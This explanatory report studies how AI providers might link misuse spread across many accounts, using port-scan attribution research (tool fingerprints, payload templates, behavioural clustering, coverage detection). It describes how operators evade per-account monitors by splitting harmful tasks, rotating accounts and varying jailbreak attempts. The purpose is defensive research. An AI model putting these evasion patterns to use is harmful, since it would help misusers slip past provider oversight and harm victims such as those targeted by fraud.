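# Detecting AI misuse spread across many accounts with methods from port-scan attribution

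## Misuse spread across many accounts, and why port scans are a comparison

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, called providers here, offer AI models over the internet. Customers use the models through accounts, and the provider keeps records of their requests. Someone who wants to misuse a model can spread the work over many accounts. Suppose a fraudster who plans to cheat small firms with fake invoices opens twenty accounts. One account asks for a polite payment reminder, another for a German translation of a reminder, a third for help with a web form, and a fourth for a way to sort a list of email addresses. Each account sends three requests and then stops. Honest bookkeepers send requests like these every day, so a reviewer who saw only one account's requests would have no grounds to object, even though the sixty requests together make up a fraud.

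A campaign is activity from several accounts or machines that one operator directs towards one aim. Accounts that take part in a campaign are called colluding accounts, and to find the campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Defenders of computer networks have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. Attackers survey networks from many machines at once so that no single machine does enough to stand out, and defenders group the machines by their tools, their timing and how they divide up the targets. Whether those methods would work on a provider's records depends on assumptions about tools, operators and what the records contain.

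### What a port scan is

Every machine on the internet has a numeric address with tens of thousands of numbered ports. A service, such as a web or mail server, waits for connections at one of these ports. Another machine can check for a service by sending a connection attempt to an address and port. If the connection is accepted, a service is running there. A refusal or no reply usually means there is none. A port scan is a set of such attempts, sent to many addresses or ports to find which services respond.

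Network operators scan their own networks to find services with known weaknesses (Bou-Harb, Debbabi and Assi, 2014), and attackers can send the same packets to find a way in. *Cyber Scanning*, their survey of the field, separates scans from a single source (the machine or network address a scan comes from) from distributed scans. It also describes highly coordinated campaigns that probe services across the whole internet instead of one company's network.

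*Scan Correlation* (Haas, Wilkens and Fischer, 2020) defines a scan probe as one attempt to reach one port at one address, and a port scan as all the probes from one source. In a scan campaign, several sources may pool what they learn about a target. The paper reports almost ten million probes from about 199,000 sources in fifteen minutes of traffic on a cable between the United States and Japan. About 90% of those sources had sent fifteen probes or fewer. Many of them were probably not scanning, since connections also fail when a service is down or a network is congested. A defender who looks at only one such source has little chance of telling whether its probes are a small part of a campaign or accidental. A provider who looks at only one of the fraudster's accounts has much the same problem.

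### What a provider records about a request

A provider usually holds more than a network defender does. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, written for consumers, listed the following:

- name, email address and phone number
- payment information
- network address, and the rough location that follows from it
- device type, operating system and browser
- time zone, and the dates and times of access
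- the text of prompts and answers

That policy did not cover businesses that send requests through an API, the interface software uses to reach a model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its own API for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. The company also collects account, usage and billing data.

These records are incomplete, because OpenAI has agreed not to retain the prompts and responses of some approved business customers. A single account may also represent thousands of people if it belongs to a company that serves them through an app. To tell these people apart, OpenAI lets the company attach a stable identifier for each end user to its requests. The company assigns the identifiers itself, so their reliability depends on the company.

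### Why a monitor of single accounts misses the pattern

A per-account monitor judges each account or conversation alone. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a language model scores the current conversation for suspicion from 0 to 1, and the provider acts when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and each of the twenty invoice accounts scores 0.1, the provider acts on none of the accounts, because the monitor never adds the scores up. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the fraudster but also flag every bookkeeper who asked for a payment reminder. A more capable monitor would not help much, because the conversation it reads does not contain the evidence of fraud.

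Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a defence that stores up to thirty of each user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. It can detect a task that one user spreads over many sessions, but it assumes that the provider can trace all of those sessions to that user. Each new account starts with no stored prompts, so attackers may evade the defence by rotating accounts, as the researchers acknowledge.

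According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), its existing safety systems evaluated each interaction individually for customers whose content it does not retain. These systems therefore could not connect interactions even within one account. OpenAI listed repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts among the risks that may show only when several interactions are viewed together. It previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and passes only a limited signal to OpenAI staff.

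A cross-account monitor pools evidence from several accounts, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to pool. Trying every combination is impractical because a provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of twenty. Port-scan research offers candidate rules.

### The forms that distributed misuse takes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is over doing it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The post gives a typical prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless alone, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed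 at one narrow capability, suggest distillation. Distillers need many exchanges, which limits how thinly they can spread them across accounts. At three requests per account, 16 million exchanges would take more than five million accounts.

A split task is a harmful task that an operator divides into parts that each look harmless and sends from separate accounts. The invoice fraud is an example. Each account can send very few messages. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a malware developer who used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

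Some operators instead repeatedly try to get past a model's refusals or other protections, varying the wording until something works. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one organisation that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for drawing out the model's hidden reasoning. An operator can make such attempts from one account or spread them over many, so the volume per account may be high or low. Unlike a piece of a split task, a single attempt often looks suspicious by itself. The attempts also tend to resemble one another. When Brown and colleagues had six people attack their 2026 monitor for two months, the attackers reused variants of the same attempt under different user names.

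A relay is a reseller that forwards many customers' requests to a provider through a pool of accounts. Anthropic traced one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. Relays also carry the other forms of misuse. According to Anthropic's February post, one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Distillation and relays normally leave hundreds of requests or more per account, whereas split tasks leave few, and scattered attempts to get past refusals can also leave few.

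### The correspondences to be tested

Two terms in the table come from network measurement. A fingerprint is a recurring trait of traffic that suggests a shared tool. For example, some scanning programs send all their probes from one fixed port. A telescope is a block of unused network addresses whose owner records everything that arrives. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact an unused address, so the record is mostly scans and stray traffic.

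| Port scans | AI requests | Assumption behind the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Account | One operator controls the account for as long as the provider gathers evidence about it. |
| Probe | Request | One request carries little evidence, and evidence from many requests adds up. |
| Scanning tool | Prompt template or client software | An operator keeps the same tool across accounts, and unconnected users seldom share its fingerprint. |
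| Scanned address | Requested capability | Analysts can sort requests into distinct capabilities, which an operator divides among accounts as a scanner divides addresses. |
| Telescope | Provider log | The log covers enough of the campaign, and analysts can tell harmless traffic apart from it. |

A prompt template is fixed wording into which a program inserts changing details, and client software is the program that sends the requests. For port scans, Haas and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers keep using the same technical tools during a campaign and so behave consistently. Their method compares sources on ten features. Some, such as the port a probe is sent from, reflect the tool, while others, such as the ports it tries to reach, reflect what the attacker wants to know. The data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's post would count as a trace of the tool, and the capability that the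 prompts exercise as the target.

In the invoice fraud, the capabilities are translation, letter writing, web design and sorting a list. To link the accounts by target, an analyst would have to notice that these four are steps in one scheme. Linking them by tool would mean finding something the operator reused across accounts, such as a turn of phrase, a program or a payment card.

### Linking and attribution

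Linking means concluding that several sources or accounts belong to the same campaign, while attribution means naming the person or organisation behind them. A provider could find that all twenty invoice accounts used the same odd template within one hour, close them, and never learn who opened them. In the ScopeCreep case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts and described the operator as apparently Russian-speaking, without naming anyone.

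Linking accounts to each other also takes different evidence from identifying who is behind them. Anthropic listed synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods among the signs that connected one set of accounts. To name the laboratories behind its three campaigns, it relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In one campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Attribution often needs a fact from outside the provider's own log. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of publicly reported hacking groups. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

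Evidence can reliably link accounts to one another and still leave doubt about who runs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) put its assessment of attribution in a separate section from the company's observations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reported that OpenAI tied parts of the activity to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence. A company needs only to link the accounts to close them, but a public accusation also requires identifying who runs them, which outsiders can seldom check.

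### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of real campaigns that a detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If ten campaigns run in a month alongside 10,000 harmless accounts, a detector that catches eight of the campaigns has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 100 of the harmless accounts, its false-alarm rate is 1% of accounts per month. At a provider with a million harmless accounts, the same rate would wrongly flag 10,000 customers a month. When campaigns are rare, most alarms can therefore be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

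Both figures depend on what one counts. A monitor that flags each harmful request with a probability of only 5%, independently of the others, has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of flagging at least one of the sixty requests in the invoice fraud. Its detection rate is therefore 5% counted by request but about 95% counted by campaign. False alarms add up in the same way. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per request, a bookkeeper who sends sixty harmless requests has a 45% chance of at least one flag. A single flag in the invoice fraud also exposes only one of the twenty accounts, and the other nineteen stay open unless the provider links them to the flagged one.

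Published results often use different units for detections and false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as it works. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, which are pieces of a recorded session. Neither figure measures how many campaigns such a monitor would find. Brown and colleagues (2026) do count campaigns. They treat a campaign as caught once the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, and they report false alarms as a share of harmless conversations. Because a block on the last request of an attack counts the same as a block on the first, they also measure how many steps the attacker completes before the monitor reacts.

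## Linking port scans by the tools and timing behind them

Much of what researchers know about distributed scans comes from network telescopes, which are monitored blocks of unused IP addresses. Some of the traffic that reaches them is a side effect of attacks elsewhere. For example, if an attacker floods a website with packets with forged sender addresses, some of the website's replies go to the telescope. Analysts can filter out these replies because they carry different control flags from packets that open a connection. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis et al., 2024) studied ten years of traffic from a telescope of about 71,500 addresses at Delft University of Technology. It reports that scans made up 98% of the unsolicited traffic over TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email connections.

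Linking is much easier in a network telescope's data than in a provider's log, because the analyst can assume that nearly every source is scanning and only has to work out which sources belong together. Most of a provider's customers are harmless, so even a low rate of wrong links could hide a small campaign among false matches. People running scans also want replies, so they have to send from real addresses, although the machine at an address may be rented or hijacked.

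A telescope records only a small fraction of each scan. IPv4, the older and still standard version of internet addressing, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so roughly one in 60,000 randomly aimed probes reaches the Delft telescope. The telescope records a probe about every ten minutes from a source that sends 100 a second, and about every seventeen hours from a source that sends one a second. Analysts therefore have to link slow sources using a few packets from each.

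### Marks that scanning tools leave in packets

Every packet begins with a header, whose fields include the addresses and ports of both sides, a 16-bit identification number and, under TCP, a 32-bit sequence number. Ordinary programs leave these fields to the operating system, which keeps a list of open connections. A scanner that contacts millions of machines would need an enormous list, so the fastest scanners keep none. Many calculate the sequence number from details such as the target's address. The target's reply refers back to that number, so the scanner can repeat the calculation to recognise replies to its own packets.

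Calculations like this leave patterns that outsiders can check. In *Remote Identification of Port Scan Toolchains*, Ghiëtte, Blenn and Doerr (2016) read the source code of four scanners, worked out the patterns they produce and confirmed them in tests. Griffioen and colleagues later used these patterns and one for Mirai, malicious software discovered in 2016 that takes over devices such as home routers and makes them scan for further victims. ZMap and Masscan are free programs that can scan the whole IPv4 internet from one machine in an hour or less.

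| Tool | Mark in its probes | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| ZMap | The identification number is always 54321. | Random numbers by default since early 2024 |
| Masscan | The identification number equals a bitwise combination (exclusive-or) of the target address, target port and sequence number. | Griffioen and colleagues mention none and still tested for the mark in 2024 traffic |
| Mirai | The sequence number equals the target address. | No single official version; many people have modified the published code |

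A packet with a random identification number has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the Masscan pattern by accident. The Delft telescope received 345 million scan packets a day in 2024, so chance could produce about 5,000 matches a day. The chance that two packets from the same source both match by accident is only about 1 in 4.3 billion. A few packets are therefore enough to identify the tool with near certainty.

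ZMap's fixed number had no technical purpose except to let network monitors recognise the tool, and anyone could change it in the published code. The developers removed it "to prevent fingerprinting of scan traffic", according to ZMap's *Releases* page. In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) compared fixed and random numbers in test scans of a tenth of the IPv4 addresses and found no significant difference in how many machines answered, so it seems few networks had used the fixed number to block ZMap. The number is disappearing slowly because many people run outdated versions. Those who update first are probably not typical, so the traffic that still carries the number gives a skewed picture of ZMap's users.

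ZMap leaves a second trace that is harder to remove: the order in which it scans addresses. It does not record which addresses it has already tried, so it needs a rule for visiting each one exactly once in a scrambled order. It repeatedly multiplies by a fixed number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime slightly larger than the number of addresses. With the prime 7 and the multiplier 3, starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. *Identifying and characterizing ZMap scans* (Mazel and Strullu, 2019) showed how to recognise ZMap from this order, with or without the number 54321.

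The order in which ZMap probes addresses is also better evidence of a common operator than the value 54321, which every copy of older versions sends. ZMap sets the order with a multiplier that it picks at random for each scan, and machines that share a scan use the same one, so two sources with the same multiplier probably took part in the same scan. However, recovering the multiplier takes heavy computation, and Griffioen and colleagues judged it infeasible to do for every source in their data. Lost packets and custom exclusion lists make recovery harder.

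Defenders can also look for shared header patterns without knowing the tool in advance. Griffioen and Doerr (2020) grouped slow distributed scanners this way in *Discovering Collaboration*. The approach struggles with a group that randomises nearly all header fields and sends few packets from each machine, as Ionescu (2024) points out in *Detecting Collaborative Scanners Using Clustering Methods*. Other researchers have therefore used evidence outside single header fields.

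### Scan Correlation: ten weak signals combined

Haas and colleagues worked with live traffic, not with a telescope, so they first had to separate scanners from ordinary users whose connections had failed. Their Scan Correlation algorithm has four steps:

1. A monitoring program records failed connection attempts and groups them by source.
2. A filter removes sources with very few probes. On the full data the minimum was ten, which left 27,244 of about 199,000 sources but kept 94% of the probes.
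3. The algorithm compares every pair of remaining sources on ten features and gives each feature a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. It averages the ten values, giving some features more weight than others, and merges similar sources into campaigns.

The two port features, the ports that probes come from and the ports they try to reach, have a weight of 4 each. Five features have a weight of 2:

- whether the source probes several machines
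- whether it probes several ports on one machine
- whether it repeats probes
- how close its address is to the other source's address
- how close the two sources are geographically

The IP version, the number of targets and the number of probes each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 21. Numbers of targets or probes count as similar if they are the same order of magnitude, since machines that share a job rarely divide it perfectly.

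To form campaigns, the algorithm starts with each source in its own group and merges the two most similar groups. It then recalculates the average similarities and repeats the merging step until no two groups are similar enough to merge. Haas and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.15, which seems to be the largest difference allowed, so a merger would require a similarity of at least 0.85.

On this reading, the weights make it harder to link machines in campaigns that span countries. Suppose two machines are in different countries, have addresses with no leading digits in common, and match on everything else. They lose 4 of the 21 points and score about 0.81, so the algorithm does not merge them directly. If they were in the same country, they would lose at most 3 points and score at least 0.86, which is enough for a merger. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that closeness does not help identify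 a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control, when its machines are spread around the world.

The algorithm found 1,955 campaigns in fifteen minutes of traffic. They contained 19,373 sources, 71% of those that passed the filter, with an average of about ten per campaign. In one campaign from France, 27 of the 32 addresses in a small block sent probes from port 30443 to port 30443, and each probed between 591 and 799 machines. Another campaign had only two sources, both in the Netherlands, which together sent 1.8 million probes, almost a fifth of the total.

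Haas and colleagues had no list of real campaigns to check their results against, so they could not calculate recall or a false-alarm rate. They chose the cut-off by looking for a bend in a curve and then inspected examples. Finding 27 neighbouring addresses that behave identically is strong evidence of coordination, but it is not fully independent evidence, because closeness of addresses had already helped to form the group.

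They also tested how much a defender who sees less traffic would find. When they kept only the traffic of a network with about 65,000 addresses, 33% of the sources fell into distributed campaigns. For a network of 256 addresses, about 20% did. Smaller networks probably do miss links, but the filter was also looser in these two tests and admitted many sources with only a few probes, so the percentages do not show how much of the drop comes from seeing less traffic.

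### Templates behind randomised payloads

A TCP probe usually contains no message, because a scanner can learn whether a port is open without sending one. UDP does not open a connection first, and many services answer only a valid request, so a scanner has to put a meaningful message, called a payload, in its first packet. *Clustering Payloads* (Ghiëtte and Doerr, 2022) used these payloads to link sources. Its method is the closest in this section to comparing the text of prompts.

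Their data, from a telescope of about 65,000 addresses, contained 104.5 million probes to DNS, the system that translates names such as example.org into addresses, and 620.7 million to NTP, which synchronises clocks. Searching for identical payloads would have missed most of the variety in the DNS probes. The 28 most common payloads each arrived at least 50,000 times, but more than 30,000 arrived only once. Many scanning programs insert a random number or name into each request, so every probe from one program can look unique.

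To recover the fixed wording, Ghiëtte and Doerr took a random sample of 70,000 probes and converted the payloads into a uniform notation that handles both text and binary data. For each pair, they counted the fewest edits needed to turn one payload into the other. A clustering program then grouped payloads that were few edits apart, without needing the number of groups set in advance. Within each group, another program lined up the matching parts of the payloads. The parts that never varied became the fixed text of a template, and the rest became blanks. Finally, they matched all remaining probes against the templates to find patterns the sample had missed.

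In one template, the queries were for random names that all ended in a domain of the Ruhr University Bochum. In another, the requested name stayed the same and only the query's identification number changed. The method also separated two groups that used the same kind of nine-character random name under different domains, so it distinguished scans that may have shared a program but differed in what the operator had entered.

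Ghiëtte and Doerr tested the method on three months of DNS probes from 2018, about ten million a month. The templates matched 96.04% of all probes. They examined all 184 groups by hand and judged 97.28% of them valid. That second figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because 150 of the groups contained only identical payloads and were easy to get right. It implies five invalid groups, and if all five were among the 34 groups with varying payloads, about 85% of those harder groups were valid. A group was valid if one template could have produced its payloads, which doesn't prove that one operator sent them.

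Timing provided better evidence on that point. For April 2021, the researchers labelled each source by the templates it used and plotted when and how fast it scanned. Sources with the same template tended to start and stop together and to send at the same speed, although the grouping had not used timing or speed. In the two largest campaigns, each source sent about one packet every hour and a half, far too few for a monitor that checks each source separately to notice. The researchers judged this agreement by eye and gave no error rate for the campaigns.

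Templates also go out of date. More than 80% of the DNS scan packets in the 2021 data followed patterns that had not appeared in the earlier years. A list of templates from those years would have missed them, so a defender has to keep extracting new ones.

### Clustering slow scanners by behaviour

Even if an operator randomises both headers and payloads, the machines may still behave alike because they follow the same instructions. Koertshuis (2024) tested this idea in *Scanner Clustering*, a master's thesis from Delft. The thesis forms groups without using source addresses and then uses the addresses only to check the results, which avoids the partial circularity in the French example.

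Koertshuis used 10.2 billion packets that the Delft telescope collected in June 2023. He kept the four billion with ZMap's mark and removed sources that had scanned nearly the whole telescope, since those are easy to detect one by one. He then described each remaining source by five numbers:

- how many different telescope addresses it contacted
- how often it appeared
- when it first appeared
- how long it was active in total
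- how many different ports it tried

Koertshuis put the five numbers on comparable scales and treated each source as a point in five-dimensional space. The DBSCAN algorithm forms a cluster wherever enough points lie close together and leaves out isolated points. He started with a minimum of ten points per cluster, and no cluster in his results is smaller, so he would have missed a campaign run from five machines.

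Koertshuis based his main check on how ZMap divides a scan. If H machines share a complete scan equally, each should contact about O/H of the telescope's O active addresses, so H should be close to O divided by the average number of addresses each machine contacts. In a simulation with 254 machines and 196,608 telescope addresses, the formula predicted 774.05 addresses per machine, which matched the simulated average. In the real data, one cluster contained 50 rented servers that each contacted about 1,252.5 of the 62,883 active addresses. Dividing 62,883 by 1,252.5 gives 50.2, so the cluster appears to contain the whole campaign. Koertshuis also measured how far the machines' targets overlapped.

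The program found 62 clusters, and Koertshuis labelled three of them noise. The result looks better when counted by clusters than by sources, because the two largest clusters, which mixed several scanners with unrelated traffic, held 5,000 of the roughly 8,100 clustered sources. Some small clusters also failed the check. One contained 17 sources, but according to the formula, a complete scan at their pace would need about 346.

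The program did not always group a whole campaign together. It split one campaign of 359 machines into three clusters because machines rented from different companies performed slightly differently. In another case it found 22 sources, while the formula gave an estimate of 63. Koertshuis then searched for others that scanned about 1,000 addresses a day at around four in the morning, and found 15 more. He concluded that the operator was probably not attempting a complete scan, so 63 may have been the wrong number to expect. A provider could likewise use the shared traits of a first cluster to search for accounts it missed.

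Koertshuis used ZMap's mark to select the data, so the thesis does not show how well the method works on unmarked traffic. Ionescu's bachelor thesis, also from Delft, partly fills this gap by excluding packets with the mark. He divided the traffic of February 2024 into about 4.4 million sessions, starting a new session whenever a source had been silent for more than three hours. He then compared five programs for clustering the sessions by start, end, duration, average gap between packets and number of packets, and found that DBSCAN performed best.

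Since Ionescu did not know the real campaigns either, he rated each cluster by the origin of its addresses. Clusters from a single block of addresses got the best rating, and those from a single internet company, a single country, or up to three blocks or companies got lower ratings. He also chose DBSCAN's settings by counting how many clusters earned the best rating. This favours campaigns whose addresses are concentrated in a few networks or one country. A correct cluster of machines from ten countries and ten companies would receive no rating, even though a method that ignores addresses is most useful for such campaigns.

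### How scanning changed between 2015 and 2024

Methods that rely on marks work only while scanners keep using marked tools. Griffioen and colleagues tracked this over ten years, using one to two months of data per year, with more than 45 billion packets from over 45 million sources in total. Daily scan packets rose from 11 million in 2015 to 345 million in 2024, and scans per month rose from 33,000 to 1.3 million. They counted activity as a scan only if one source contacted at least 100 telescope addresses at an estimated 100 packets a second or more across the internet. Their figures so leave out the slowest campaigns, such as those Ghiëtte and Doerr found.

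Griffioen and colleagues could trace 25% of packets to well-known tools in 2015, 92% in 2020 and over 95% in 2022. By 2024 the share had fallen to 39%. They attribute the fall partly to scanning organisations that stopped using the version of ZMap with the fixed number. Some operators may also have written their own tools. A defender who tested mark-based linking in 2022 would have greatly overestimated how much traffic it would cover two years later.

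ZMap's mark still appeared in 59% of all scans in 2024, up from 22% the year before. The number of machines running these scans grew from 25,809 to 41,038, while the total packets they sent fell. Griffioen and colleagues suggest that more operators were dividing scans among several machines, which ZMap makes easy. If they are right, it has become more necessary to link scans, while the simplest way to do so is disappearing.

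IP addresses have become a poor substitute for the marks that scanning tools leave in their traffic. Outside known scanning organisations, few sources scan more than once. In more than half of the internet's larger address blocks, scanning activity at least doubled or halved from one week to the next on average. Lists of known scanners therefore go out of date quickly, and a defender who wants to recognise an operator next month has to rely on how the scans behave.

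### One tool, many operators

Ghiëtte and colleagues suggested in 2016 that identifying a scanner's software could reveal machines that collaborate in one campaign, but machines that share a popular tool may have different operators. A defender who took ZMap's mark as proof of a common operator would have merged all 41,038 machines that carried it in 2024 into a single campaign.

Durumeric and colleagues describe a wide range of ZMap users. Researchers have based more than 300 papers on its data. Security companies use it to find their customers' exposed machines, and the largest stream of ZMap traffic came from Google's cloud service, where the main user was the security company Palo Alto Networks. Attackers have run ZMap from hosting companies that tolerate abuse, and between 2021 and 2023, variants of two botnets, Mirai and Medusa, included it in their software. Two scans made with ZMap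 may therefore have unrelated operators. Similarly, an AI provider could mistake thousands of strangers for one operator if they had all copied a prompt template from the same website.

A mark shared by two sources is stronger evidence of a link when it is rare in comparable traffic. In early 2024, ZMap sent 99.5% of the packets aimed at a port used to manage one brand of router, so two sources that probe that port with ZMap have almost nothing distinctive in common. ZMap sent only 12% of the packets aimed at the port for telnet, an old remote-login service, so the same match there would be somewhat more informative. A mark found only in one group's private software would be much stronger evidence.

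Research and commercial scanners add a different problem, because their machines often do work together. Griffioen and colleagues found that organisations which openly announce their scanning made up 0.16% of sources but sent 32.63% of the packets. One of Koertshuis's clusters correctly grouped machines from the University of Michigan, which were harmlessly scanning the same port every seven days. Griffioen and colleagues separated such cases using a commercial catalogue of known scanning organisations. A linking method cannot do this by itself, because coordination looks the same whatever its purpose.

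When a scan comes from a hijacked machine, such as a router infected with Mirai, the address leads to the machine's owner, who normally has no part in the scan. Mirai's mark does not identify the botnet's operator either, because the source code became public soon after Mirai's discovery and competing groups built their own versions. By 2020, scans with the mark targeted 99.6% of all TCP ports, whereas the original version had looked mainly for telnet. Home connections also change addresses from time to time, so one infected device can appear as several sources.

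Rented servers can also change hands, so a server used in a campaign may have had another customer the day before. About 70% of the ZMap packets in Koertshuis's data came from DigitalOcean, which rents out servers by the hour. Koertshuis found some machines that had been active before the rest of their cluster. The earlier activity could have come from a previous customer or from the same operator running a test. In the case he examined closely, he found no other source that had behaved the same way at the time, and concluded that the operator had been running a test.

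The traces most specific to an operator are the choices made for a single scan, such as the start time, the speed, the set of ports or ZMap's random multiplier. People who merely downloaded the same program will seldom match on all of these. Timing and ports can still coincide when many people react to the same news. Griffioen and colleagues saw scanning of the affected port rise sharply after a serious software flaw was announced, then return to normal within weeks. During such a surge, unconnected groups may scan the same port with the same tool on the same day, but they have no reason to divide the target addresses among themselves without overlap.

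## Linking port scans by the targets they share out

An operator who scans a network from several machines works more efficiently by giving each machine a different part of it. Unconnected scanners don't divide up their targets this way, so a defender can look for sources whose targets together cover the network with few gaps and little overlap. This works even if the sources have no header fingerprint in common.

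Analysts first spotted coordinated port scans by eye. According to Gates's doctoral thesis, *Co-ordinated Port Scans* (2006), staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recognised about ten in one year by noticing dozens of sources that appeared suddenly and whose targets hardly overlapped. The thesis and Gates's later paper, *Coordinated Scan Detection* (2009), describe a program that searches for such groups of sources automatically.

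### Coverage, hit rate and overlap

Gates calls one port at one address a target. Her term for a campaign of port scans is a coordinated scan, which has a single instigator behind several sources. A defender cannot observe the instigator. The detector instead examines the combined targets, using three measures:

- **Coverage** is the stretch of addresses from the lowest to the highest one probed, as a share of the whole network.
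- **Hit rate** is the share of addresses within that stretch that the sources actually probed.
- **Overlap** between two sources is the number of addresses that both probed, divided by the number that at least one of them probed.

Suppose a network has sixteen addresses, and an operator assigns them in turn to four machines. Machine A probes addresses 1, 5, 9 and 13, B probes 2, 6, 10 and 14, C probes 3, 7, 11 and 15, and D probes 4, 8, 12 and 16. No two machines probe the same address, and the other measures rise as the defender combines their scans.

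| Machines combined | Coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13/16 = 81% | 4/13 = 31% |
| A and B | 14/16 = 88% | 8/14 = 57% |
| A, B and C | 15/16 = 94% | 12/15 = 80% |
| A, B, C and D | 16/16 = 100% | 16/16 = 100% |

Gates set the minimum hit rate at 95% to allow for a few lost packets. Only the complete group passes, because if the defender had missed any one machine, the other three would have a hit rate of at most 80%.

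Suppose four strangers scan the same network. A student probes addresses 1 to 4, a security company 5 to 8, a hijacked router 9 to 12 and a criminal 13 to 16. Coverage and hit rate are again 100% and overlap is zero, so the detector would wrongly report a campaign.

The risk of such an accident depends on the shape of the pieces. If four strangers each pick four of the sixteen addresses at random, the chance of a perfect fit is about 1 in 174,000. If each picks one of the four neat blocks at random, the chance is 24 in 256, or about 9%. Searching through many scans raises the risk further. If twenty strangers each scan a random block, there is a 98.7% chance that they cover every block, which lets the detector assemble a perfect group from them. On a network with thousands of addresses, scattered pieces practically never fit by accident, but neat blocks fit as easily as before. A good fit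 is strong evidence only if strangers would be unlikely to choose pieces of that shape.

### How the detector searches

Choosing scans that fit together resembles the set-covering problem in mathematics, where the goal is to find the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Gates illustrates it with nine points and four sets, where two different choices of three sets cover every point. Finding an exact solution takes too long for large collections, so programs usually work greedily, adding whichever set looks best at each step.

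The usual greedy method starts with the largest set. That would be a poor start here, because a single scanner may have probed the whole network alone. Gates reversed the order and started with the smallest scan, since an operator who divides the work produces small ones. For each port, the search goes as follows:

1. Take the list of scans that another program has already detected, and put the smallest one in the group.
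2. Add the scan that overlaps least with the group, provided it covers at least one new address.
3. If the group's overlap exceeds a chosen limit, remove the scan that overlaps most. A scan that fails twice is out for good.
4. When every scan is either in the group or out, check that the group has more than one source, enough coverage, little enough overlap and a high enough hit rate.
5. If the group fails, find the longest run of addresses that nobody in it probed, discard the scans on the smaller side of that gap, and check again.

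The program then removes the sources it found and repeats the search until no group passes. It also merges groups on different ports if they share at least 95% of their addresses or at least 95% of their sources.

Step 5 lets the detector find a campaign against part of the network, but only if that part is continuous. Gates distinguished 21 kinds of scanner by what they want to learn, and the detector handles nine of them. An operator who probes only known mail servers, for example, leaves large gaps and fails the hit-rate test.

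### What the tests found

Gates tested the detector on 87 campaigns she created on an isolated test network. The target was a /16 network, which has 65,536 addresses. She used two existing scanning programs: DScan, which assigns targets at random, and NSAT, which assigns them in turn. Neither produced any overlap, so she modified DScan to add some. The campaigns used 2 to 100 sources, probed one to five ports, covered 10% to 100% of the network and had an overlap of up to 20%. She mixed each campaign with 100 to 1,000 scans recorded on four US government networks in March 2005.

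The detector found 61 of the 87 campaigns, a recall of 70%. It identified every source in 47 of them and at least 86% of the sources in the other 14. It found no sources in the remaining 26 campaigns. Recall depended heavily on the choice of tests. The detector found 28 of 48 campaigns (58%) when Gates set every condition to an extreme value, and 33 of 39 (85%) when she drew the conditions at random.

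She then fitted formulas to the results to estimate performance under other conditions. In her slides for *Coordinated Scan Detection*, Gates hypothesizes that the detector can achieve a recall of at least 98% with a false-alarm rate below 1% on /16 networks, and concludes that it can. The false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated scans that the detector wrongly assigns to a campaign. The first four rows below come from the slides, and the last two are calculated with the same formulas. All assume no overlap.

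| Coverage | Sources | Ports | Unrelated scans | Estimated recall | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 5 | 100 | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 100 | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 100 | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 500 | 70% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.6% | about 0 |

Only two of the ten combinations on the slides meet both conditions, and those two have full coverage, no overlap and just 100 unrelated scans. The hypothesis therefore holds in favourable cases but not for /16 networks in general. With 50 sources and two ports, 80% recall requires a campaign that covers at least 68% of the network and appears among no more than 500 scans. Overlap of up to 20% had little effect on recall in these tests but raised the false-alarm rate.

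The thesis had set a stricter goal of recall above 99% on networks of both 256 and 65,536 addresses. Its formulas gave an estimated recall of 99.2% on the larger network under the best conditions. The estimate fell to 61% on the larger network and 31% on the smaller one when every condition had a middling value and the scanning program was DScan. The detector did work on unfamiliar traffic, finding 42 campaigns at least in part in 50 further tests with new background scans on a network of 32,768 addresses.

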